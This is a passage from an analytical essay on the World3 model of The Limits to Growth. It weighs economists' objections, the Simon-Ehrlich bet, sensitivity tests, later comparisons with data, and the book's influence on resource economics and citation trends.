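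Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, did something similar in 2000 when he wrote that the standard run had "proved to be a good description of actual developments this far". The comparison was fair as long as the run's assumptions held. But anyone who counts a close match in the model's favour must also count a poor match under the same conditions against it.

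## Objections to the model that do not rest on misreading

Some critics understood that the scenarios were conditional and still thought World3 was wrong. Their strongest argument is that people respond to scarcity and keep inventing, and that a model that leaves this out will show a collapse whatever the real world is like. If they are right, continued growth need not end in collapse. Most of the other objections only change the date of the collapse or make the result less certain.

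William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and later a Nobel laureate, presented much of this case in 1973 against World2, the earlier model that Forrester had described in *World Dynamics*. In an interview with Oltmans (1974), in *On Growth*, Nordhaus complained that in Forrester's model population grows faster as people get richer, technology never improves, and prices never rise when something becomes scarce.

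The complaint about population was the weakest. Nordhaus compared one of Forrester's equations with birth rates and incomes in real countries. In Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018), Bardi recounts Forrester's reply that the equation described the effect of income alone, while in real countries other things were changing too. When Forrester ran the whole model, birth rates fell as incomes rose, roughly as in the data. Richer families in World3 also want fewer children, so the complaint hardly applies to *The Limits to Growth*.

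Nordhaus wrote in 1973 that Forrester had not drawn a single relationship or variable from actual data. But by 1992 he accepted that Meadows and colleagues had fitted some of World3's equations to data, and he praised their documentation as unusually careful.

### Scarcity and prices

If miners use up the best copper ores and the price of copper rises, poorer deposits become profitable to mine, so known reserves grow even before anyone finds new ore. Mining companies also spend more on exploration. Builders and cable makers switch to aluminium or plastic where possible, scrap dealers collect more old copper, and engineers look for ways to use less. These responses slow the price rise and spread the adjustment over decades. This can happen without anyone foreseeing a shortage or agreeing on a plan, because each buyer and seller responds to the price.

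Cassen and Cointe (2022) point out in *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways* that World3 has no prices and no direct way for one material to replace another. Nordhaus wrote that in Forrester's similar model "human society is a population of insentient beings". He told Oltmans that its people go over the cliff like lemmings, without trying to economise or recycle.

Meadows and colleagues replied that they had included many of the effects of prices without modelling prices themselves. They counted the discovery of new resources and the substitution of one resource for another among the technologies already built into World3. That is partly why extraction takes little capital in World3 for so long. Once this changes, they argued, a high price makes it profitable to mine poor ore but does not reduce the machines and energy that each tonne of metal requires.

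Robert Stavins, commenting on a later paper by Nordhaus, described research in which resource prices follow a U-shape, falling while exploration and technology are improving and then rising as both bring smaller gains. A price that is still falling may therefore give little warning of scarcity. This delay doesn't justify the sharp decline in World3, though, because if buyers start to economise as soon as prices turn upwards, they may have decades to adjust.

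Prices work best for things that somebody owns and sells. Stavins noted that the resources in most danger were often renewable ones, such as fisheries and wild species, because anyone could take them without paying for the damage. Some species die out once their numbers fall too low, even if hunting stops. His example was the passenger pigeon, which hunters exterminated without shooting every bird. He thought "overshoot and collapse" could make sense in such cases, but added that this was not what the modellers had in mind.

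On its own, the price objection shows that a shortage of metals or fuels would probably come later and more gradually than in World3. It would refute the model's conclusion only if affordable substitutes kept appearing.

### The bet between Simon and Ehrlich

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, accepted with John Harte and John Holdren. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and calculated how much of each metal $200 would buy at that September's prices. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in September 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. Ehrlich's side could lose at most $1,000, but Simon's possible loss had no limit.

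World population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, yet all five metals became cheaper after inflation. The $1,000 bundle was now worth about $424, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon was lucky that the bet started in 1980. Metal prices were high that year, a recession soon cut demand, and the price of tin crashed in 1985 when an international agreement to support it broke down. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later calculated that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in roughly six out of ten of the ten-year periods from 1900 onwards.

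This is consistent with the long fall in resource prices reported in *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus 1992), because Nordhaus measured prices against wages, which had grown much faster than inflation. By that measure, the prices of four major minerals had fallen by between 1.6% and 2.4% a year over about a century. A metal whose price only kept up with inflation would have become steadily cheaper relative to wages, while a bet like Simon's on the same metal would have been about as likely to lose as to win. Both measures are reasonable, but Nordhaus's is closer to what matters for living standards because it shows how many hours people must work to buy a kilogram of copper. He also found that most of the long decline had stopped by about 1970.

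The bet tested whether a growing population would push up metal prices within ten years, which Ehrlich and Simon disagreed about. It did not test World3, which has no prices. The closest equivalent in the model is the share of capital that goes to extraction, and that share would have stayed flat until about 2014 even if resource use had grown by 4% a year. World3 therefore gave no reason to expect costs to rise during the 1980s, so a win for Ehrlich would not have supported it either.

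### Technology that keeps improving

In 1992 three of the original authors published *Beyond the Limits*, using almost the same model. Nordhaus answered with a much smaller one, designed so that anyone could see what drove the result. In his model, output (Y) depends on technology (H), labour (L), natural resources (R), land (T) and capital (K):

Y = H × L^0.6 × R^0.1 × T^0.1 × K^0.2

The exponents show how much each input matters. With 1% more labour, for example, output rises by 0.6%. Nordhaus assumed that the labour force and population grow by 1% a year, that resource use falls by 0.5% a year as stocks run down, that the amount of land is fixed, and that capital grows as fast as output. If technology improves by h a year, the growth of output, g, is

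g = h + 0.6 × 1% − 0.1 × 0.5% + 0.2 × g,

which gives

g = (h + 0.55%) / 0.8.

People get richer only if output grows faster than the population, so g has to be above 1%. That requires h to be above 0.25% a year.

In Nordhaus's model, if technology never improves, income per person falls by about 0.3% a year, and people are 27% poorer after a century. If technology improves by 1% a year, they are about two and a half times as rich. World3 leaves out this improvement, which Nordhaus put at 1% to 2% a year historically in developed countries, at least four times the rate needed to keep income from falling in his model.

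This result depends heavily on the fixed exponents, though, which imply that labour and capital can always replace scarce resources without much trouble. Nordhaus acknowledged this and showed that if a resource has no good substitute, its exponent rises towards 1 as it becomes scarce, and output depends more and more on that resource alone. In the extreme case, Y = H × R, and technology has to improve by 1.5% a year instead of 0.25% to make up for both the 0.5% fall in resource use and the 1% growth in population. That rate is still within the historical range, but no longer comfortably so, and it would be higher if the resource ran down faster.

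His model also has no delays, so it cannot overshoot. Even without technical progress, it shows a slow decline rather than a crash. It is therefore a good answer to the claim that growth must stop, but it is much less informative about what happens if it does.

Nordhaus thought his algebra had not settled the dispute with the pessimists, which he called "ultimately an empirical one". A price system, he wrote, "can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it". Using separate studies of energy, minerals, land and pollution, he estimated that limits on resources and the environment would lower annual growth in income per person up to 2050 by about 0.3 percentage points, from about 1.6% to 1.3%. He stressed that the figure was very tentative and left out problems such as tropical deforestation.

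### What the Sussex group changed

The Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex carried out the most thorough test of technical progress in World3 itself. Donella and Dennis Meadows visited the group in July 1972 and gave it their technical papers, well before the equations were published. Thirteen researchers then wrote a critique, published outside Britain as *Models of Doom* (1973). Hayes, in *American Scientist*, called it the most carefully argued rebuttal of *The Limits to Growth*.

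The Sussex researchers added continuing technical progress to the parts of the model that lacked it. According to MacNeil's *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (2025), they found that adding it throughout the model had the effect of "indefinitely postponing the catastrophes". Progress in farming pushed any physical limit on food production beyond the end of the run. The researchers claimed only that the planet's limits were less pressing than they appeared in World3, not that it had none.

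Meadows and colleagues replied in the same volume. Cassen and Cointe explain that the team had sorted technologies into three groups. World3 included those in wide use, such as modern medicine and birth control. Users could switch on others that were feasible but not yet common, such as large-scale recycling and pollution control. The team left out anything not yet invented, because they did not want to stake the future of society on technologies whose side effects nobody could assess. They also remarked that exponential growth naturally continues when "exponential technologies" are added to the model.

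The remark is fair, but it applies equally to their own runs. Suppose output grows by 4% a year. If pollution per unit of output is cut once, to a quarter of its original level, as in the book's technology runs, total pollution is back where it started after about 35 years. If pollution per unit instead falls by 2% every year, total pollution takes about 73 years to quadruple. If it falls by 4% every year, total pollution never rises. The MIT team assumed one-off improvements and found that they delayed collapse, while the Sussex group assumed improvements that never stopped and found that they prevented it. Neither result is surprising given its assumption, and running the model cannot show which assumption is better.

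Nordhaus and the Sussex group have the stronger argument about technology in general, which has improved fairly steadily for two centuries. But progress that raises output does not necessarily save resources or cut pollution. The book's conclusion is wrong only if progress in saving resources and cutting pollution keeps pace with growth for as long as growth continues, because slower progress would only delay the outcome the book describes.

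### Pollution

Meadows and colleagues had a further answer to the objection that prices or mining technology would solve the problem. In their model, pollution ended growth even with the doubled resource stock and recycling, which they labelled "unlimited" resources. This is a serious reply to the price objection, since factories usually pay nothing for the air they pollute.

World3's weakness is its pollution sector. The Sussex researchers pointed out that very few reliable data on pollution existed worldwide, so the modellers' judgement largely decided the result. An early critic, writing in Resources' *Limits to the Growth Debate*, thought the book overrated both the dangers of pollution and the cost of controlling it, though he wanted its general thrust taken seriously. By 1992 Stavins could cite evidence that many kinds of air and water pollution rise as poor countries industrialise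 and then fall as they grow richer. World3 would not show this pattern unless someone switched pollution control on.

Carbon dioxide emissions per person did not follow that pattern but kept rising with income. Nordhaus's own equations allow for a limit in this case. If a pollutant becomes catastrophic above a certain threshold, and nature removes a fixed share of it each year, then emissions in the long run cannot exceed the amount nature removes at that threshold. For illustration, he supposed that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would be catastrophic. Doubling it would add about 600 billion tonnes of carbon, and nature would remove 1/120 of that, or 5 billion tonnes, each year. Since about two-thirds of emissions stayed in the air at first, the world could emit 7.5 billion tonnes a year, only a quarter more than it did at the time. Without cleaner technology, output could also grow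 by only a quarter.

Nordhaus added that nobody had shown these assumptions to be realistic, and he expected warming to cost only about 2% of world income by 2050. Still, his example shows that the logic of the pollution runs was sound. If the modellers had the wrong threshold, the date of collapse would change, but this route to collapse would disappear if people could cut pollution cheaply enough or if there were no threshold.

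### Small changes in the numbers

In 1976 P. J. Vermeulen and D. C. J. de Jongh changed World3's parameters, the fixed numbers in its equations, one at a time and then in combination. They reported that changing three of them by 10% each in the simulated year 1975 averted the population collapse. *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019) describes the three parameters as how much capital it takes to produce a unit of industrial output, how long machines last, and what share of output people consume.

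The three changes can add up to a large one, so this is less damaging than it looks, even though nobody knew these numbers to within 10%. Suppose that the economy in the earlier example, with 100 units of capital, sends half of all its goods to consumers, and that three numbers each change by 10% in the direction that slows growth.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capital needed per unit of goods | 3 | 3.3 |
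| Share of goods going to consumers | 50% | 55% |
| Share of goods that are new capital | 20% | 15% |
| Life of a machine | 20 years | 18 years |
| New capital each year | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Capital worn out each year | 5 | 5.6 |
| Change in capital | +1.3 | −1.2 |

Growth is the small difference between two larger numbers, so modest changes to both can eliminate it. Vermeulen and de Jongh tested changes that would reduce growth and changes that would increase it. Presumably the changes that slowed industry averted the collapse. If so, those changes roughly matched the book's own advice, since its stabilized run also avoids collapse by stopping industrial growth.

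The objection still has some force, because if such small changes are enough, the world might avoid collapse without anyone adopting the policies the book recommended. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) goes further and says that the modellers had to "tune" sensitive parameters to get their published results. Sensitivity alone does not show this, since a model can be sensitive even if its makers chose every number in good faith.

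Turner notes that the modellers defended the model by saying they were interested "only in the broad behavior modes" of the system. Heath and colleagues tested this defence by running the model a million times, varying all the parameters at once. In some runs population peaked above 10 billion, about 3 billion higher than in the standard run, and by 2030 the middle 90% of runs covered a range of 3.76 billion people. Yet more than 95% of runs had nearly the same shape as the standard run. A small number of runs avoided any sharp fall without a change in policy.

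The result also answers a worry that Nordhaus raised in 1992. He showed that even a very simple model of population and food can behave chaotically, with a tiny change at the start leading to a completely different future. In his chaotic example, however, each generation is about four times as large as the last while land is plentiful. At the 1970 growth rate, world population would not have doubled in 30 years. Heath and colleagues found plenty of uncertainty in World3, but little sign that its general course was unpredictable.

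Their test is less reassuring than its million runs suggest. Where data were scarce, they had to choose the likely errors themselves, and they called some of these choices "essentially arbitrary". They also varied each parameter independently, so few runs would have combined several changes that all slowed industry. Most importantly, they varied only the parameters and not the equations. World3 has a stock of nonrenewable resources and no separate renewable source that could take over, which, they wrote, makes a collapse nearly guaranteed. Agreement among the runs therefore does not rebut Nordhaus or the Sussex group, who objected mainly to what the equations left out.

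Adding renewable energy might not change the outcome either. Heath and colleagues cite a 2012 energy model by Michael Dale and colleagues in which total energy production falls sharply after 2060 even though renewable production grows strongly.

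## What later data say about the World3 scenarios

Meadows and colleagues fitted World3 to figures for 1900 to 1970, so only later data can test it. In 2008 Turner, a researcher at Australia's national science agency, compared three of the book's runs with what happened between 1970 and 2000. He found that the world had stayed closest to the standard run, which ends in collapse. Others have since repeated the comparison with newer data and a newer version of the model. They agree that World3's runs matched much of the growth but disagree about which run fits best. Their results are weak evidence about whether a collapse will follow.

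### Measuring the fit

Turner used the normalised root mean square deviation, a standard measure of how far a model's figures lie from the observed ones. He took the gap between the model's figure (m) and the observed figure (o) every five years, squared each gap, averaged the squares over the n dates and took the square root. He then divided by the average observed figure, so that he could compare quantities with different units:

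deviation = √( Σ(m − o)² / n ) / average of o.

Squaring the gaps stops those above the data from cancelling those below, and gives one large gap more weight than several small ones. The measure has a weakness that invented figures can illustrate.

| Date | Observed | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 105 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 115 | 110 |
| 3 | 120 | 125 | 120 |
| 4 | 130 | 135 | 120 |

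Run A is 5 above each of the four observations. Run B matches the first three and is 10 below the fourth. Both have a root mean square gap of 5, or 4.3% of the average observation, but growth continues in run A and has stopped in run B.

Turner therefore also compared levels and rates of change at the end of the period. At date 4 the observed figure and run A both rise by 10, while run B doesn't rise, a difference of −100% in rate of change. If run B had fallen, the difference would be below −100%. Turner allowed differences of up to 20% in level and 50% in rate of change, which he judged to be within the uncertainty of the data and the model.

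### Which run fits best

These are Turner's results for the year 2000. A plus sign means the model's figure was too high, and a range means he used more than one set of data.

| | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | 0% | −25% |
| Birth rate | +15% | +5% | −30% |
| Death rate | +40% | −10% | 0% |
| Food per person | −5% | +100% | +25% |
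| Industrial output per person | +5% | +35% | +10% |
| Services per person | −5% to +30% | +35% to +80% | +45% to +90% |
| Pollution | +15% | −55% | −55% |
| Resources remaining | −25% to −5% | 0% to +30% | −10% to +20% |

The standard run is clearly the closest on food, industry, services and pollution. Turner concluded that it matched nearly all the data in both size and trend, but his figures support this only for size. The standard run's rate of change was off by more than 50% for deaths, pollution and resources, and also for services if measured by literacy instead of electricity use.

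World3 matched the observed population because it had too many births and too many deaths, and the two errors cancelled out. In 2000 there were roughly 22 births and 9 deaths for every thousand people, so a birth rate 15% too high adds about 3 people per thousand, and a death rate 40% too high removes about 4. Turner argued that a serious flaw in one part of World3 would probably make its other results wrong too, so a good overall match was some evidence that the model was sound. His population result is a counterexample, because the total matched despite a large error in the death rate.

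Still, the model came closer to the actual population in 2000 than simple extrapolation did. Growth at the 1970 rate would have produced about 6.9 billion people, and the book's own text forecast 7 billion. The standard run was close to the true figure of about 6 billion.

*Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) extended the comparison to about 2010, although its industrial data stopped in 2007. The standard run still fitted best. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Herrington, 2021) used the 2004 version of World3, which its makers had adjusted to fit data up to 1990. Herrington compared four scenarios with data on ten quantities, including two new ones, human welfare and the ecological footprint (a measure of people's demands on land and sea). The scenario she added has doubled resources, and pollution causes its collapse.

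For each quantity, she counted which scenario came closest while staying within limits like Turner's. Ties count for every scenario involved, so the rows add up to more than the number of quantities. In her earlier master's thesis, written under the surname Branderhorst (2020), she also repeated Turner's comparison with the 1972 runs.

| | Standard run | Doubled resources | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world | None |
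|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner (2014), 1972 version | 6 | not included | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Branderhorst, 1972 version | 3 | not included | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Herrington, 2004 version | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Herrington had expected the standard run to fit the data best. It no longer did, even among the 1972 runs, so the change was not simply due to the newer model. In the two scenarios that fit best, growth stops within about a decade of her study. A collapse follows in the scenario with doubled resources, and a moderate decline in the 2004 technology scenario.

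Herrington's ranking of the scenarios is fragile. On human welfare, the technology scenario ranked best because its rate of change was 40% too low, within the 50% limit, while the doubled-resources scenario's rate was off by 62%. The welfare levels in all four scenarios were within 4% of the data. Herrington warned that another year's figures could change such results.

A different method did change the ranking. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), by Nebel, Kling and colleagues, used the same version of the model and found the standard run slightly closer to the data than the run with doubled resources, with total deviations of 0.332 and 0.347. It compared yearly percentage changes for five of its eight quantities, whereas Herrington mostly compared levels. Both methods are valid, but a ranking that depends on which one is used cannot show which kind of limit the world is approaching.

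### Refitting the model

Nebel and colleagues let 35 of World3's parameters vary to fit the model to data from the last 50 years. Starting from the run with doubled resources, a program tried 60 values for each parameter, kept the one change that most reduced the total deviation from the data, and repeated the process. They gave more weight in the total to the data series they considered more accurate.

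| Quantity | Data series | Weight | Deviation, standard run | Deviation after refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Number of people | 1 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| Industrial output | Index of industrial production | 0.5 | 0.806 | 0.474 |
| Food per person | Calories per day | 0.7 | 1.059 | 1.108 |
| Pollution | Carbon dioxide in the air | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.337 |
| Resources | Use of fossil fuels | 0.5 | 0.703 | 0.757 |
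| Services per person | Education index | 0.5 | 0.929 | 0.619 |
| Human welfare | Human Development Index | 0.7 | 0.089 | 0.178 |
| Ecological footprint | Ecological footprint | 0.7 | 0.462 | 0.343 |

The total deviation fell by 18%, from 0.332 to 0.272. Most of the improvement came from industry, pollution and services. The fit worsened for food and resources, and the deviation for welfare doubled. The worse fit for resources matters because resource depletion causes the collapse in the refitted run.

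The program changed 21 parameters. It raised the initial stock of resources by 30% and the area of potential farmland by 32%. It cut the time needed to develop land for towns and industry from ten years to about six months, and lengthened the delay before pollution does harm from 20 to 116 years. Some of the new values are implausible. For example, the share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%, although it cannot exceed 100%.

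The largest change was to the lifetime of industrial machinery, which rose from 2 years to 15. The starting value looks like a mistake, since half of all machines would wear out every year and industry could hardly replace them, let alone grow. If so, part of the refit corrected this error.

The refitted run still overshoots and collapses. Nebel and colleagues say its peaks are higher and mostly come a few years later than in the standard run, but they give few exact dates. Food and population follow that pattern. Industrial output peaks higher but earlier, around the time they were writing in 2023, and pollution peaks about 50 years later, towards the end of the century. Nebel and colleagues place the collapse between 2024 and 2030, but also write that the timing of the peaks "cannot be relied upon".

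They repeated the search with other weights and other starting stocks of resources. Each search produced different parameters but a similar total deviation, and every version of the model showed collapse. This suggests that the collapse doesn't depend on one particular set of parameters. It may still depend on the equations, which were the same in every search, as they had been in the test by Heath and colleagues.

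### Why a match on growth says little about decline

Resource depletion and pollution are the two main limits on growth in World3, and neither had much effect during most of the years that these studies compare. Extraction costs stay low until nearly half of the resource is gone, so until then industry grows equally fast whether the stock is small or large. Pollution also does almost no harm at first. Turner notes that pollution at the 2000 level shortens life expectancy in the model by about 0.2%, and that shortening it by 10% requires 40 times the 1970 level.

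Two World3 runs with very different limits can match the same past data equally well. A good match is evidence that the model describes growth correctly, but not that its assumed limits are right. Herrington found that her scenarios barely diverged before 2020, and that the two that fitted best were among the hardest to tell apart.

The amount of resources left might have distinguished the World3 scenarios, but nobody knows how large the original supply was. Turner assumed that metals would never run short and counted only energy. His low estimate of the original supply, 60,000 exajoules, leaves out most coal, on the assumption that environmental politics will keep it in the ground. His high estimate is 150,000 exajoules. The share remaining in 2000 was 76% by the low estimate and 91% by the high one. The technology run matches the 91% figure, the stabilized run lies between the two, and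 the standard run is only about 5% below the 76% figure, so the comparison rules out none of them. Even with the low estimate, Turner calculated that extraction costs would not rise noticeably until about 2030.

Herrington's resource comparison has a further problem. She reports the same curve for the standard run and the run with doubled resources, because she expressed both as a fraction of the stock in 1900. But if two stocks shrink by the same number of tonnes, the larger one loses a smaller fraction. The two curves should therefore have differed, which would have helped decide between the runs.

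Pollution is just as hard to measure. By Herrington's figures, pollution in the standard run was 59% too high compared with carbon dioxide and 20% too low compared with discarded plastic. Even for carbon dioxide alone, the result depends on the baseline. Turner and Herrington counted only the amount above the 1900 level of roughly 300 parts per million. An increase from 400 to 402 parts per million is 2% of that excess but 0.5% of the total. Nebel and colleagues compared yearly percentage changes and do not mention subtracting a baseline. If they used the total, this may help explain why their refit delayed the pollution peak by half a century.

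In 2014 Turner tried to test the mechanism of collapse directly. Oil companies were getting between 10 and 20 units of energy for every unit they spent on extraction, so extraction was using 5% to 10% of the energy produced. He treated this as equivalent to the share of capital used for extraction and found that it agreed with World3 at the point where half of the resource is left. This agreement is not very informative, because the model's share stays flat until that point and the steep rise that causes the collapse comes later.

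Turner also ran the model assuming that extraction stays cheap until much less of the resource is left. The collapse came one to two decades later and was steeper. The date of collapse in the standard run therefore depends heavily on a part of the cost curve that nobody has yet been able to check.

Rodrigo Castro objected to these comparisons on other grounds, arguing in 2012 that it was premature to infer an imminent collapse from simulations. *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025) cites him for the point that World3 is sensitive to its parameters and starting values. Turner replied by rerunning the three 10% changes that Vermeulen and de Jongh had tested. The changes only delayed the collapse, which came after industrial output per person had stayed level for decades. This is a good answer to the claim that small changes avert collapse. His other argument, that an oversensitive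 model could not have matched forty years of data, is less convincing because small changes can have little effect on a model's results during growth but greatly alter when growth ends.

### The turning points so far

A few of the modelled turning points were due before Herrington's data ended but had not happened. In all four of her scenarios, food per person was already falling, while the observed supply was still rising. The standard run's rate of change for food was 342% too low. Death rates had begun to rise in every scenario but were still falling in reality. The food result is less certain because the data stopped in 2013. Still, agreement within 20% on levels should not obscure the opposite directions of change.

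In the standard run, industrial output per person also levelled off or fell, depending on the data used for comparison, while the real figure kept growing. In 2012 Turner wrote in *On the Cusp of Global Collapse* that this scenario "leads to global collapse by about 2015". His 2014 paper put the start of a sharp industrial decline at about 2015, a rise in death rates at 2020 and a fall in population at about 2030.

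Nebel and colleagues note that death rates rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964. They also mention falls in the welfare and education indices. But 2020 was the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, and they acknowledge that World3 cannot reproduce such short-term events.

The most recent test comes from a supporter of the model. In *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, Warm (2026) entered the refitted parameters into the same program and got a slump in industrial output by 2025 at the latest. He wrote that the slump "did not occur". Motor vehicle production, which he used to represent world industry, peaked in 2017, fell, and peaked again in 2025. World crude oil output in August 2025 almost equalled its November 2018 record. Cereal and meat production showed no decline up to 2023, the last year in his data. Population growth has slowed since 2017, but the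 population now exceeds 8 billion and is still rising.

Vehicle production is a narrow proxy for world industrial output, and it favors the pessimistic case more than most products would because it has barely grown since 2017. Even so, it has not slumped as predicted. Food and population are less of a problem for the refit because it projects that they will peak later than industrial output.

Warm said the pandemic had distorted the data used in the refit. He raised the initial stock of resources by another fifth, which moved the modelled peak of industrial output to about the time he was writing. He found that three different initial stocks fitted vehicle production about equally well, and that choosing between them would require figures for 2026 to 2028.

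| Version | Peak of industrial output |
|---|---|
| Standard run in the 1972 book, as Warm reads it | 2010 |
| The same run, output per person, as Turner reads it | About 2015 |
| Main run in the technical report, as Warm reads it | About 2018 |
| Standard run in the 2004 version, as Warm reads it | About 2020 |
| Refit by Nebel and colleagues | About 2023 |
| Refit by Warm | About 2026 |

Some of this movement is reasonable, because better data should change an estimate. But if users refit a model after each missed date, it will always fit past data, so its next date deserves little confidence until one of its predicted dates proves correct without further adjustment.

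### Refuted, vindicated or not yet tested?

The main conclusion of the 1972 book covers the years up to 2072, so it is wrong to say that events have refuted it. That verdict is much fairer for the dates that later writers attached to the model. Neither the industrial decline that Turner expected from about 2015 nor the slump in the refitted run happened on time. The most likely error in the standard run is its stock of resources. According to Herrington, Jørgen Randers admitted in 2000 that fossil fuels had proved more plentiful than assumed in the run. He then expected pollution to stop growth instead, so the error weakens that scenario more than the general argument.

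Calling World3 "vindicated" overstates the evidence, and Turner himself described the agreement with later data as "not a complete validation". Obsant's *Limits to Growth was right about collapse* relies on all three comparisons, but they could not test whether collapse would happen. The comparisons confirmed several decades of growth, which Nordhaus and the Sussex group also expected, so that growth is not evidence for World3 over its critics. The model deserves some credit for getting the approximate size of several trends right thirty years ahead.

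The central claim, that continued growth would end in collapse, is best described as not yet tested. That description should not extend to the turning points that were already due, some of which did not appear. A fall in industrial output would not be enough to confirm the claim. Turner wondered in 2014 whether the 2008 financial crisis was an early sign of collapse, though he accepted that its immediate cause was debt. A pandemic or a war could also cut output. A fall would support World3's explanation only if extraction were also taking a growing share of the world's capital, or if pollution were seriously damaging harvests and health.

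## What the dispute did to attention to resource limits

Bardi thinks the ridicule did lasting damage. By the 1990s, he writes, *The Limits to Growth* was "everyone's laughing stock", and a study that could have become a major advance in science had failed to generate further research. He reckons the world lost more than thirty years. Attention to resource limits did fall after the 1970s, starting well before the 1989 *Forbes* article he calls the turning point. Cheap oil and a change of government in Washington probably explain more of the decline than ridicule does, and people continued to raise many of the same worries under the name of sustainable development.

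### Counting citations

Knott (2022), in *Expert Reception of The Limits to Growth*, measured scholars' attention using the Web of Science, a database of journal citations. She found 3,785 articles citing the 1972 edition. One large group came from economics, business and planning, and another from environmental studies. The number of articles per five-year period dipped in the 1980s and 1990s and rose again after Turner's favourable comparison of 2008, which roughly fits Bardi's account.

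These are raw counts, and scholars publish more articles every decade. A dip in citations therefore means the book's share of attention fell even further, and part of the later rise would have happened even if interest had stayed flat.

Even so, scholars kept citing the book. Knott mentions an earlier analysis that found 2,417 citing articles, an average of 75.5 a year, which implies 32 years of citations, from 1972 to 2003. Because some citations could be hostile, Knott read 490 articles from environmental journals and judged 402 of the mentions neutral, 64 positive and 24 negative. But the book was most likely to find support in environmental journals, and she did not check economics journals. She also pooled articles from 1973 to 2019, so her totals cannot show whether writers were harsher in the 1990s.

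Knott then searched HathiTrust, a large collection of scanned library books, and found the phrase "limits to growth" in 22,215 of them. Use of the phrase peaked soon after 1972 and gradually declined. About 8,345 of these books lacked "Meadows", "1972" or both, and Knott suggests that their authors were using the phrase without referring to *The Limits to Growth*. The method is crude, since an author can discuss *The Limits to Growth* without giving its date, but it suggests that citations miss some of the attention people paid to the idea.

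Outside universities, interest seems to have faded early. The number of articles on population in three periodical indexes fell sharply from the early 1970s. In 1976 Lincoln Gordon, a senior fellow at the research institute Resources for the Future, complained in *Resources* that supporters and opponents were "still fighting over the wrong question". He thought growth undoubtedly had ultimate limits, but that no one could prove they were close. By 1978 Francis Sandbach was writing about the rise and fall of the debate, eleven years before the *Forbes* article.

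### The economics of exhaustible resources

Bardi's complaint about research is fairer if it refers only to World3. Couix (2019) describes how the economists Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz strongly criticised the book while building their own models of growth with limited resources. Solow's 1956 growth model had left out natural resources.

They could draw on a 1931 paper by Harold Hotelling. Suppose a mine owner can sell a tonne of copper today for $1,000 more than it costs to extract, and can earn 5% interest on the money. She should dig it up now if she expects the profit on that tonne to be less than $1,050 next year, and wait if she expects more. Owners will be content to sell some copper and keep some only if the profit on a tonne rises at the rate of interest. A coming shortage should therefore raise the price long before the mines are empty, provided that owners expect the shortage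 and trust that they will still own the copper.

Solow took up the subject in an address to the American Economic Association in December 1973. According to Dissent's *Mill, Malthus, and Growth Without End*, he began with the opening passage of Hotelling's paper, about "the world's disappearing supplies of minerals, forests, and other exhaustible assets", which could have been written in 1972.

In other work from this period, Solow asked whether a society with a fixed stock of resources could keep up its standard of living for ever. A simplified version of his argument uses the exponents from Nordhaus's later model. Suppose that population, land and technology never change and machines never wear out, so that output depends only on capital (K) and resource use (R):

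Y = K^0.2 × R^0.1.

Doubling capital raises output enough to offset cutting resource use to a quarter. Output therefore stays constant if resource use falls in proportion to 1/K², where K is capital. In this example, capital starts at 100 units and grows by 2 units every year.

| Year | Capital | Yearly resource use | Total used so far, in years of use at the starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 0 |
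| 50 | 200 | 25% | 25 |
| 150 | 400 | 6.25% | 37.5 |
| 450 | 1,000 | 1% | 45 |

After t years the total is 50t / (50 + t), which approaches 50 but never reaches it, so a stock with a static reserve index of 50 years would never run out. If the two exponents were equal, resource use could fall only in proportion to 1/K, the total would grow without limit, and any fixed stock would eventually run out.

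The result depends on being able to replace resources with machines indefinitely. By year 450 this economy makes the same quantity of goods from a hundredth of the original flow of materials and fuel, and it is hard to say whether a real economy could. Solow himself wrote in 1974 that the world could "get along without natural resources" if it was very easy to substitute other things for them (quoted in Gómez-Baggethun and Naredo, 2015, *In search of lost time*). Quoting him without that condition repeats the mistake *Forbes* made with the 1972 book.

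This research became a lasting part of economics. Heal's *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources* collected Hotelling's paper and several from 1974, and Stiglitz later wrote a chapter for Resources for the Future on whether growth can continue when resources are exhaustible. *The Limits to Growth* doesn't deserve all the credit, because Solow gave his address two months after the 1973 oil embargo began.

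Ridicule may have discouraged some research, but researchers who took the limits more seriously founded their own field. The journal *Ecological Economics* began in 1989, the same year as the *Forbes* attack, and Knott notes that its opening editorial credited the 1972 book with escalating the debate over energy and resources. It published 26 articles citing the book between 1994 and 2003, and 59 in the following eleven years.

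### Global 2000 and the Reagan administration

The US government's main study of the same questions was *The Global 2000 Report to the President*. President Jimmy Carter ordered it in May 1977 as a one-year project, but it took more than three years, according to Resources for the Future's *Entering the Twenty-First Century*. *Influence of Limits to Growth and Global 2000 on U.S. Environmental Governance* (Lerner, Fujikura and colleagues, 2016) explains the delay. The team, drawing on thirteen federal agencies, had a draft within six months, but the review took two years. Carter's public relations staff then worried about bad news during his re-election campaign, and the team went through fourteen drafts of the summary.

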